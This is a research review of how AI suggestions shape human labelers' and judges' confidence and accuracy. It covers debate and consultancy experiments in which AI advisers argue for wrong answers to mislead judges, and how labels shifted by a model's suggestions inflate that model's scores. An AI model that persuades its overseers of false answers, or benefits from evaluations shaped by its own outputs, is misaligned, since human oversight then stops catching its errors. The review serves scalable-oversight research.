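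Other professionals differ in when, or whether, they learn that a judgment was wrong. A forecaster may wait a year to see whether an event happens. An auditor who overlooks a false entry may find out only if the company later gets into trouble, and a forensic examiner may never learn that a match was mistaken. In the income-prediction experiment, the AI's stated confidence had more influence on people who did not learn the right answers. If professionals respond the same way, those who work longest without feedback have the most reason to be tested on cases with known answers.

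## Confidence reported by AI-assisted labelers and judges

A label is a human verdict on an item, such as "this reply is accurate", that developers use to train and test AI systems. Labelers seldom learn whether a label was right, because their verdicts usually serve as the reference answers. When there is nothing better to check a label against, the labeler's low confidence may be the only sign that it is wrong.

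A team can use labelers' reported confidence to choose which labels to recheck, to give confident labels more weight in training, and to decide when to call in a scarce expert. Suppose a wrong label costs $100 and an expert who would correct it charges $20 per label. The expert is worth calling when the chance of an error is above 20%, so the team sends her every label with a confidence below 80%. If AI help makes labelers 15 points overconfident, they report 85% confidence in labels that have a 30% chance of being wrong, and the team doesn't send those labels to the expert.

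### Labelers who see a model's suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens when labelers review a language model's suggestions instead of labeling from scratch. They recruited 410 people online, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each excerpt, labelers chose any themes that applied from a list of 20, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Most people labeled 20 excerpts, and five people labeled each excerpt.

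A comparison group worked without suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's suggestions in one of three forms: a plain list, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or choices already highlighted on the form. The researchers repeated the plain-list version with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston.

At the end, labelers rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in their answers overall. On the New York material, every group that had seen suggestions was significantly more confident than the comparison group, by a small to medium amount. The result for Boston is unclear because one sentence in the paper reports both a significant rise in task confidence and no such rise. The suggestions did not save time. Labelers of the New York excerpts averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although they spent some of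 the extra time rating how helpful the suggestions were.

Labelers gave one rating for the whole task, so the study could not identify which labels they doubted. It also could not determine whether the added confidence was justified, because the themes are matters of interpretation and there were no independent reference answers. The closest it came to a test was two check questions on which earlier labelers had almost all agreed. Labelers failed 11.6% of these checks, with no significant difference between the groups, although those who saw suggestions felt they understood the task better. The questions were probably too easy to reveal a subtle change.

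GPT-4's suggestions changed the labels themselves a great deal. A majority of the five labelers chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked for an excerpt when they worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they worked with them. All five labelers agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its themes when they worked unaided and on 38% when the form highlighted its choices. Research teams often treat agreement among labelers as evidence that labels are reliable, but here it rose because all five people had seen the same suggestions.

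### How assisted labels flatter the model

Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same model answers against each set of labels. Their measure, the F1 score, runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the themes the labelers chose and adds few others. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. On one theme, health education and support, GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

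Suppose a model labels 70 of 100 yes-or-no items correctly and a labeler working alone gets 80 right, with independent errors. They agree on 62 items, so the model scores 62% against her labels. Now suppose she sees the model's answers first and adopts them on half of the 38 items where she would have disagreed.

| | Labeler works alone | Labeler gives way on half |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are right | 80% | 75% |
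| Model's score against the labels | 62% | 81% |
| Model's true accuracy | 70% | 70% |

The model's score has risen by 19 points even though the labels have become worse. If agreeing with the model also makes the labeler more confident, giving more weight to her confident labels will raise the model's score further.

The rise in the real F1 scores may not all be error. With 20 themes to keep in mind, unaided labelers probably overlooked some that GPT-4 caught, in which case 0.47 was too low. Without independent reference answers, no one can tell how much of the rise came from corrected oversights and how much from undue influence. But the change could mislead anyone who used the labels for research. Unaided labelers marked 4 excerpts as showing that people based vaccine decisions on data, while labelers who saw GPT-4's plain list marked 19.

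Testing a different model on the assisted labels may not solve the problem. Llama scored 0.62 when the researchers treated GPT-4's labels as correct, but 0.44 when they used labels from unaided people. The two models resemble each other more than they resemble the labelers, so labels shifted toward one model's answers would probably raise the other's score too.

### Judges who hear one adviser or two

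Labeling gets harder when labelers can't check an AI's answers. One proposed remedy is to have AI advisers argue for answers before a human judge. In debate, two advisers defend opposing answers. In consultancy, a single adviser defends one answer, which is wrong half the time in most of these experiments. This makes consultancy a harsh test, because a labeler's usual AI assistant is right more than half the time.

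*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early version with human advisers. Its 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from a university debate team, served as both advisers and judges. The judges answered two-choice questions about science fiction stories that only the advisers could read and quote from. They were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Their expected calibration error was 0.11 in debate and 0.17 in consultancy, but the smaller number of consultancies (96, against 154 debates) may account for part of that calibration gap.

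In every set-up, judges were overconfident when they reported 90% confidence or more. In debates between humans, answers given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. Under the scoring rule, a judge who put 99% on the wrong answer lost 6.6 points, compared with 1 point for answering 50%. However, the score affected only a judge's place on a leaderboard, not her pay.

Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 was the adviser. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with calibration errors of 0.16 and 0.17 respectively. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended the wrong answer, and judges did better in those cases than when it defended the right one.

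In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions but selected the language models' most persuasive arguments. Human judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy, and they were better calibrated in debate, where they tended to be underconfident. The researchers chose these 21 judges from 30 after a training phase and gave them weeks of practice. The judges couldn't report more than 95% confidence, which limited how overconfident they could be.

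The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) already had opinions about the subject, COVID-19, whereas those in both earlier experiments had no prior opinions about the stories. Thirty-four held mainstream views, and 34 doubted vaccines and masks and thought the virus was man-made. They marked factual claims about the disease as true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then went through three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisers and answered again. The study produced 448 sessions with one adviser and 448 with two.

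| | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Brier score | 0.272 → 0.231 | 0.266 → 0.335 |
| Outcome variance | 0.233 → 0.210 | 0.237 → 0.240 |
| Miscalibration minus resolution | 0.039 → 0.021 | 0.029 → 0.095 |

Someone who answered 50% every time would have a Brier score of 0.25. The judges did slightly worse than this on their own, slightly better after debate, and much worse after consultancy. The last two rows, calculated from the first two, separate the effects of accuracy and confidence. Slightly more than half of the improvement after debate came from better accuracy. Nearly all of the worsening after consultancy came from confidence, because accuracy hardly changed. Judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, especially when they reported more than 80%.

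The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of debate, because the 51 debate judges had all judged consultancies first and the researchers had picked them for thoughtful work. Their first answers were about as accurate and well calibrated as those in the consultancy sessions, but they may have read arguments more carefully. This selection cannot explain why calibration got worse during consultancy.

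Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people recruited online, most of whom judged a single case with one or two Claude Opus 4.5 advisers. The cases concerned unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as lab-grown embryo models. Before and after hearing the arguments, each judge chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

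| | Debate (92 judges), before → after | Consultancy (80 judges), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Mean confidence | 58.2 → 67.9 | 57.4 → 73.4 |
| Net confidence, in points | +17 → +10 | +6 → +25 |

Confidence rose more in consultancy, where accuracy did not improve, than in debate. If judges used 0 ("not at all confident") to mean a pure guess, net confidence falls from +38 to +26 in debate and rises from +27 to +38 in consultancy. Whether or not judges used 0 this way, debate reduced overconfidence and consultancy increased it.

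The evidence that debate made judges more accurate than consultancy did is weaker. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. With groups this small, the final difference of 9 points could easily be due to chance. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, and their confidence from 53.1 to 57.1, but neither increase was statistically significant.

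### Why hearing the other side may help

In consultancy, a judge cannot easily tell whether an adviser has no contrary evidence or is hiding it. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser. A debate opponent has a reason to produce that evidence. If a capable opponent tries and fails to refute a claim, the judge has good reason to become more confident in it.

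An opponent also gives the judge reasons she might be wrong, which people rarely look for themselves. These reasons may lower her confidence in right and wrong answers alike, so they can reduce overconfidence without helping her tell the two apart. Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident, which fits that explanation.

Debate gives less protection when an adviser argues badly or the judge stops too soon. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the honest adviser had failed to use important evidence. In 25%, the judge had decided after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled human advisers raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate but lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Khan and colleagues similarly found that more persuasive advisers made AI judges more accurate in debate and less accurate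 in consultancy. Hearing only one side may therefore become riskier as models get better at arguing.

### When the judge knows the AI's answer

People checking an AI's output usually know which answer the AI gave and that it is generally right. They therefore expect to agree with it, which encourages confirmation bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this situation with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a probability for their answer, questioned the language model GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. The model's own answer, which the researchers had recorded beforehand, was right on three of each person's four questions.

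After the conversation, participants were right 71% of the time, significantly less than the 75% they would have got by copying the model's recorded answers. The average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. They moved toward it even when it was wrong, though by less. A person who started at 50% and made the average shift would end at 82% when the model's answer was right and 69% when it was wrong.

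Half the participants had also read two arguments written by a language model, one for each answer, before the conversation.

| | No arguments shown | Arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Confidence in the model's answer after an average shift from 50% | 83% | 74% |
| Brier score | 0.329 | 0.376 |

Someone with no knowledge of the subject should be 75% confident in an answer from a model that is right 75% of the time. By that standard, people who read both arguments changed their confidence by about the right amount, while the others changed theirs too much. Those who read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong, but their Brier score was significantly worse (p = .006).

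These results are hard to reconcile. A group can be more accurate and less swayed by the model but still have a worse Brier score if its confidence matches its correctness less closely. Presenting both sides did not preserve calibration here, possibly because participants read a fluent case for each. The arguments also didn't respond to each other, so participants could not see which claims held up to rebuttal. A reporting error is possible too.

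In Recchia and colleagues' second study, participants read long GPT-4 answers and researched them online, and half also received research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Confidence in an answer is also confidence in the decision to approve it, so a labeler who has checked an answer may report higher confidence in a wrong label than one who hasn't checked at all.

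### How well confidence finds the errors

Even overconfident judges can be useful if they are less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. Khan et al. and Carro et al. tested this by keeping only judgments above a confidence cut-off. The last two rows of the table, calculated from their results, show what would happen if a team rechecked every judgment below the cut-off.

| | Khan and colleagues, cut-off 75% | Carro and colleagues, cut-off 85 |
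|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all judgments | about 88% | 61.3% |
| Accuracy above the cut-off | 94% | 75.0% |
| Judgments to recheck | 35% | 72% |
| Errors among the rechecked judgments | about 67% of all errors | 82% of all errors |

With Khan and colleagues' judges, rechecking the least confident third or so of the judgments would cover two thirds of the errors, almost twice as many as rechecking the same number at random. With Carro and colleagues' judges, rechecking the least confident 72% would cover 82% of the errors, only slightly better than choosing at random. Lowering the confidence cut-off to 75 would leave fewer judgments to recheck, but 26% of the judgments above 75 were wrong.

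Several differences between the two groups could explain this. Khan and colleagues' judges had training and long practice, and they could rely on quotations that software had checked against the story. Carro and colleagues' judges mostly saw one case each and couldn't verify what the advisers told them. A cut-off that worked for one set of labelers may not work for another.

Carro and colleagues also sorted judges who had seen the same debate into 72 groups of three and compared ordinary majority votes with votes weighted by confidence. The weighted votes were right in 65.3% of groups and the ordinary votes in 62.5%, a difference of two groups. Weighting had the same two-group advantage before the debate, so this comparison gives no evidence that debate made confidence a better basis for weighting votes.

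Other judges discussed the case in small groups after reading the debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their mean confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. Heath and Gonzalez found the same pattern when people discussed sports predictions. A labeling team that asked for confidence only after a discussion would get higher confidence ratings, but the labels would be no more accurate.

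### How far these judges resemble experts

None of these experiments tested credentialed experts judging answers in their own field. The labelers and most of the judges were members of the public. The researchers chose questions that the judges could not answer from their own knowledge, to imitate a future in which AI systems know more than the people who oversee them.

Today, a cardiologist who grades an AI's answer about heart failure can compare many of its claims with what she knows, so she should be harder for a single persuasive adviser to mislead. Schroeder and colleagues likewise suggest that specialists might resist a model's suggestions better than the labelers in their study did. But expertise does not protect specialists completely, since CORA's citations misled dermatology physicians.

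An expert's main advantage may be knowing which questions she can answer herself. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The likely explanation is that people did well by answering from their own knowledge when they had it and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it becomes less useful as models improve.

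Experts may also start out more confident than lay judges. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, 40.7% of judges who began with the right answer but low confidence switched to the wrong one, compared with 26.7% of those with high confidence. Among judges who began with the wrong answer, the adviser corrected 53.6% of those with low confidence and 41.9% of those with high confidence. If experts respond the same way, their confidence will help them resist a misleading AI when they are right but also make them harder to correct when they are wrong.

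## Collecting and correcting confidence reports on labels

Teams that build training data often combine several people's judgments of an item into one label. If the labelers report how sure they are, the team can give more weight to the more confident judgments. This goes wrong when AI help has inflated some labelers' confidence, because the labelers with the most weight may no longer be the most accurate.

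### How inflated confidence distorts a vote

For a yes-or-no item, the ideal weight for a labeler who is right with probability p is the logarithm of her odds of being right:

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

The team adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the answer with the larger total. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) includes a proof that this rule is optimal when the team knows how often each labeler errs. *Group Decisions Based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the rule with three students judging a criminal case. One is 76% sure that the suspect is innocent, and the other two are each 51% sure that the suspect is guilty. A simple majority would convict, but the weighted vote favours innocence with 75% confidence. The rule is optimal only if the stated confidence is accurate and the judgments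 are independent, and AI help can undermine both conditions.

Suppose labeler A reports 90% confidence after seeing an AI's advice but is right only 75% of the time. Labeler B works alone, reports 85% confidence, and is right 85% of the time.

| | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Weight from stated confidence | Weight from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler A | 90% | 75% | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| Labeler B | 85% | 85% | 1.73 | 1.73 |

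When A and B disagree, the combined label follows A, although B is right in 65% of those cases (assuming independent errors). The combined labels are therefore right 75% of the time, while B's labels alone would be right 85% of the time. Adding more labelers may not help. Two labelers who accurately report 70% confidence have a combined weight of only 1.69, so A would outvote them even when they agreed with each other.

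Inflated confidence does less damage when it affects all labelers equally. If every labeler's vote has twice the weight it should, the same answer still wins, and only the confidence attached to the label is too high. But if AI help inflates some labelers' confidence more than others', wrong answers can win. For example, a project that introduces an AI assistant halfway through may favour the labels from the second half.

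### Counting the AI twice

In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, a 70% expert and an 80% AI with independent errors were right 90.3% of the time when they agreed. Suppose the expert sees the AI's answer, agrees with it and correctly reports 90.3% confidence. If the team's software then adds the AI's own vote, the AI's evidence counts twice:

expert + AI: 0.85 + 1.39 = 2.23, or 90.3%

expert + AI + AI: 0.85 + 1.39 + 1.39 = 3.62, or 97.4%

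The two agree on 620 questions and are wrong on 60 of them, but a team that believed the 97.4% would expect only 16 errors. Testing the expert's calibration would not reveal the problem, because her reports are perfectly calibrated. Likewise, when she disagrees with the AI and rightly switches to its answer with 63% confidence, adding the AI's vote again raises the label's confidence to 87%.

Labeling systems that give the model a vote are vulnerable to this error. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a system that weights the model's votes by the same rule as people's. The researchers acknowledge that this creates a feedback risk, but they did not measure it because their simulation left out the model's votes.

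A team can avoid counting the AI's vote twice by combining it with the expert's unaided answer, or by using her AI-assisted answer alone. The first option still overstates confidence if she and the AI make the same mistakes. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) examines a method for combining human and model predictions that would have the same weakness, because it assumes the two are independent.

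Separate judgments can still be worth the extra work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) kept the AI's labels where it was confident and used people's labels for the rest. On the items left to people, they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The combined labels were significantly more accurate than the AI's alone, even though people were less accurate than the AI across the full set. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that decisions were more accurate when a person and an AI judged each case separately, with a tie-breaker settling disagreements, than when the person received AI advice. The tie-breaker adds one judgment for every disagreement, which would mean 380 extra judgments for the 1,000 questions in the example.

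### Recording a first answer

A team can keep the labeler's judgment separate from the AI's by using the judge-advisor design and asking her for an answer and a probability both before and after she sees the AI's output. The team can combine her first response with the AI's in a vote, and compare it with her second to measure how much the AI changed her judgment.

Some annotation projects already have annotators judge each item before they see the model's output. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) did this partly because Schroeder and colleagues had shown how strongly suggestions can shape labels. Its annotators labeled short sentences for the language-learning company Duolingo according to what each sentence reveals about the speaker, such as age or diet. In a sample that deliberately overrepresented disagreements with the model, the original human labels had often missed about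 half of the positive cases, and the model caught some of these. The project shows that the procedure is workable, but it did not measure confidence or test the reverse order, and the procedure's effect on confidence reports remains untested.

Asking experts for their own judgment before showing them the AI's may take longer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues assigned 70 clinicians to see a language model's diagnoses either before or after working out their own. Cases took an average of 688 seconds when the clinician went first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six clinicians who had not followed the instructions.

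Overall scores were similar, at 82% when the clinician went first and 85% when the AI did. However, clinicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = .026). Asking clinicians to answer first may therefore reduce quality somewhat as well as take time, although the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Everett and colleagues did not measure calibration, so their trial cannot show whether better confidence reports would outweigh these drawbacks.

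Their trial also showed that clinicians can influence the AI. The clinicians who went first gave their diagnoses to the AI along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first and 3% of the time when the AI had. A labeling team should therefore store the labeler's first answer without passing it to the AI. Otherwise the AI will sometimes agree with the labeler because it has seen the labeler's answer.

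The FDA's remedy for careless first readings, withholding the AI on randomly chosen items, would work for labelers too.

The team should also store the model's version, the answer and any confidence figure or explanation shown to each labeler, and when each of these appeared. This takes little effort, and without it nobody can tell later whether a label already reflects the AI's opinion. The team could also use the stored confidence figures to check whether labelers' confidence is drifting toward the AI's. Li and colleagues observed such a drift and found it weaker among people who received feedback. They warn that once the two confidence levels align, it becomes unclear which tasks people do better and which the AI does better.

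### Correcting confidence with known answers

To find out what a stated 90% is worth, a team can mix in items whose answers it already knows. It then fits a formula that converts stated confidence p into the accuracy f that labelers achieve at that level. One common formula works with log-odds:

log(f / (1 − f)) = α · log(p / (1 − p)) + β

An α below 1 pulls confidence toward 50%, and β shifts it up or down. For labeler A, who reports 90% but is right 75% of the time, α = 0.5 and β = 0 would fit. This lowers her weight from 2.20 to 1.10, so B's answer wins when they disagree. With the same values, a report of 80% would become 67%, and a report of 99% would become 91%.

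*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of correction with 290 people on a commercial platform for medical labeling. Participants judged whether images showed blasts, immature white blood cells that can indicate cancer. A third of the images had known answers, which participants saw after judging each one. Of the other images, 20% showed blasts. Some participants answered yes or no, and others gave probabilities.

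When blasts were also rare among the known items, correcting each person's probabilities separately increased the share of blasts that individuals missed from 35% to 40% before the correction to about 60% after it. Each person's correction required fitting two numbers to very little data. Participants had to judge at least 200 images, so someone who did the minimum saw about 67 known items, only about 13 of them blasts.

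A correction fitted to the pooled judgments worked much better. The researchers averaged nine people's corrected probabilities for each image, then corrected the averages using the known items. The resulting labels missed about 9% of the blasts and wrongly marked about 3% of the other cells as blasts. They were the best calibrated of all the versions, and an image classifier trained on them was better calibrated too. But the researchers applied the pooled correction only after the individual one, so the experiment does not show how well it would work alone.

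Participants in this experiment had no AI help. When labelers do have help, their confidence reports need separate corrections for when they agree with the AI and when they disagree. Suppose that, in the version of the 1,000-question example where the expert and the AI share some errors, the expert always keeps her own answer and reports 90% confidence.

| | Questions | Her accuracy | Corrected confidence, one curve | Corrected confidence, separate curves |
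|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agrees | 740 | 84% | 70% | 84% |
| AI disagrees | 260 | 31% | 70% | 31% |

A single curve fixes her average confidence, but her confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUC 0.50). A single curve cannot improve this as long as it preserves the order of her ratings. Separate curves raise the AUC to 0.74 and show that the team should use the AI's answer whenever she disagrees with it.

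The team should sort the labels by whether the expert's first answer matched the AI's. If she switched to the AI's answer on all 260 disagreements, all 1,000 of her final answers would match the AI's. The 740 that matched from the start would be right 84% of the time and the 260 she switched only 69%, but the team could not tell the two groups apart without her first answers.

The known answers used to correct confidence reports must also be right. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that correcting confidence to match annotators' agreement can make it less accurate. If a panel errs at random on 5% of yes-or-no items, a labeler who is right 90% of the time will agree with the panel 86% of the time, so the correction will understate her reliability. If the panel saw the AI's suggestions, the correction can overstate reliability, because labelers who repeat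 the AI's mistakes will seem to be right.

### When to refit the correction

A correction fitted with one AI model may fail with the next. If the AI in the example improved from 80% to 95% accuracy and errors were independent, an answer it shared with the expert, who is right 70% of the time, would be correct 98% of the time instead of 90%. When they disagreed, the expert would be right 11% of the time instead of 37%. An expert who kept reporting the same confidence would need a very different correction.

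Changing only how an AI displays its confidence can change the correction that people's confidence reports need. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, all 300 novices practised with the same model, which was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the model's original, cautious probabilities, another saw more extreme probabilities that matched its accuracy, and a third saw only its answers. The first group's average α rose from 0.29 before practice to 0.55 on the later test without AI, while the other groups' barely changed. Ignoring β, a stated 90% from the first group corresponded to about 65% before practice and 77% afterwards. A team that kept using the correction from before practice would have given this group's reports too little weight.

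Refitting requires new test items or new judgments of old ones, and labelers may remember answers they have already seen. The team can reduce these problems by reserving some items with known answers and never using them for feedback.

### How many items a correction needs

To estimate the accuracy of a group of labels to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a team needs roughly

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

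items, where p is the group's accuracy. If labels marked 90% really are right 90% of the time, placing them within 5 points takes 3.84 · 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 items. A margin of 10 points takes only 35. The formula treats the judgments as independent, so 14 people judging the same ten items do not provide as much information as one judgment on each of 140 items.

Correcting each person's confidence reports individually is difficult because estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgments, according to the white-blood-cell study's introduction. Research studies frequently have far fewer. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* gave each participant only four tasks, so it measured the link between confidence and accuracy across participants as well as tasks. A labeling team can start with a pooled correction and adjust it for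 each person as they label more items with known answers.

Cases where the AI is wrong are much harder to collect. If it is wrong on 5% of items, finding 138 such cases takes about 2,760 items with known answers, or 92 hours of labeling at two minutes each. The number of items doubles if labelers report about 90% confidence on only half of these cases. People are often right far less than 90% of the time when the AI is wrong, and estimating the accuracy of a group that is right half the time takes 384 cases for the same 5-point margin.

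### Planting errors

A team can reduce the labeling time by planting known errors in the AI's advice. If the AI is wrong on a third of the test items, 414 items will contain 138 errors, and the labeling will take about 14 hours.

The team then has to reweight the results to reflect how often the AI errs in ordinary work. Suppose a labeler agrees with the AI on 90% of the items it gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. When she agrees with the AI, she is right 75% of the time on the test items, but 97% of the time in ordinary work, where the AI is wrong on only 5% of items. If she reports 90% confidence when she agrees, the raw test results would make her look overconfident, although she is underconfident in ordinary work.

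Reweighting cannot correct for planted errors that are unlike natural ones. AI systems tend to make mistakes on items that people also find hard, such as the eardrum photographs that doctors often misdiagnosed even before they saw wrong advice. If a team plants errors by reversing the AI's answers on random items, labelers will easily catch many of them, and the team will underestimate how overconfident labelers are when the AI makes a real mistake. It is better to plant mistakes that the current model has made, though the team can only plant those that someone has caught.

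Frequent errors may also make labelers unusually wary of the AI. Epping and colleagues saw a comparable shift when they varied the share of blasts among the known items and kept it at 20% among the other images. When half of the known items showed blasts, participants missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms on the other images. They recommend keeping one set of known items for measurement, with the same mix as ordinary work, and another for feedback, with whatever mix best counteracts labelers' biases.

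A random audit of ordinary items would show whether labelers treat natural errors the same way as planted ones. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) uses a similar check in a system that accepts a label when two AI models agree. A person checks a random subset of the accepted labels to test the assumption that the models rarely make the same mistake. For AI-assisted labelers, an audit of 400 items would contain about 20 natural errors if the AI is wrong 5% of the time. With so few errors, the estimated catch rate could be off by about 20 percentage points, so the audit could detect only a large difference from the catch rate for planted errors.

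### Helping labelers report better confidence

A team can try to improve confidence reports when it collects them, rather than correct them afterwards. In 2024, Ma and colleagues compared three ways of doing this with 241 members of the public, who predicted people's incomes without AI. One group had to name reasons why their answer might be wrong before they rated their confidence. Another bet on their answers with coins that they could exchange for money. A third first made 20 extra predictions and got feedback on the right answers and on how their confidence compared with their accuracy. Naming reasons and getting feedback both lowered the expected calibration error compared with a control group, but betting did not. The control group had the worst calibration, yet its members were more satisfied that their confidence was appropriate than people who had named reasons or received feedback.

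Both successful methods had drawbacks. Participants found naming reasons more mentally demanding, and feedback took extra time and required knowing the correct answers. The white-blood-cell study cites earlier research in which learning the right answers alone did not improve calibration. Ma and colleagues' feedback may have worked because it also told participants whether they tended to be too sure.

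The researchers then tested the feedback with AI advice on 117 new participants. Those who had received feedback were better calibrated in their first answers and rejected the AI's correct advice less often, but they did not follow its wrong advice significantly less often. They were also more likely to choose the more confident answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, but led to more errors when the AI was wrong but confident, or right but unsure. The feedback group had also practised on 20 more items, which could explain some of its higher accuracy. Participants rated their confidence only before they saw the advice, so the experiment does not show whether feedback would prevent AI advice from inflating their confidence.

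Maier and colleagues told people how often they asked an AI for complete answers. This feedback reduced those requests, but it did not significantly improve people's estimates of their own test scores or change how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The mean AUC was 0.75 with the feedback and 0.70 with AI alone, but the test had only six questions, so each person's AUC was a very rough estimate.

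The cautious AI display improved the novices' confidence only by making it less extreme overall. The novices did not become better than the other groups at recognizing which cells were hard to judge. A pooled correction can make the same kind of adjustment afterward, without 100 practice items per person. The researchers also oppose secretly misreporting an AI's probabilities for this purpose and recommend keeping the accurate ones available.

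*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving people's confidence to whatever level would make them use an AI well, and reports that this could improve the performance of people working with AI by nearly 50%. That figure comes from a comparison, not a test of the method. The researchers asked 121 people to predict stock movements, first alone and then with an AI. When people disagreed with a correct AI, they switched to its answer 27.9% of the time if they had been confident and 41.2% of the time if they had not, which is a relative difference of 47.6%. If someone disagreed with a correct AI on 30 of 100 predictions, the difference would amount to four more right answers.

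The comparison also assumes that someone can control people's confidence perfectly and knows when to raise or lower it, but anyone who knew when the AI was right would not need the person's judgment. In the experiment, people were more confident after reading company news in a positive or negative tone than after reading the same facts in a neutral tone. Changing the tone might therefore influence whether people follow an AI. With labels, however, the team could learn less from the reported confidence about which ones to recheck, because it would partly reflect the wording. Takayanagi and colleagues distinguish shaping confidence from calibrating it.

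A registered trial with 96 doctors, *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, was designed to test whether reminders about responsibility improve calibration. One group read that they alone were responsible for the diagnosis, and another read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI. A third group got a prompt to verify the information when they disagreed with the AI, and a control group got no message.

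The trial's measure of calibration is a poor choice. It averages the absolute difference between the doctor's confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. A doctor who is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence scores 0.42. If she always reports 100%, she scores 0.30, which counts as better because lower scores mean better calibration. A message that made doctors more overconfident could therefore appear to improve their calibration. The Brier score, which squares the differences, ranks the two correctly, with 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.
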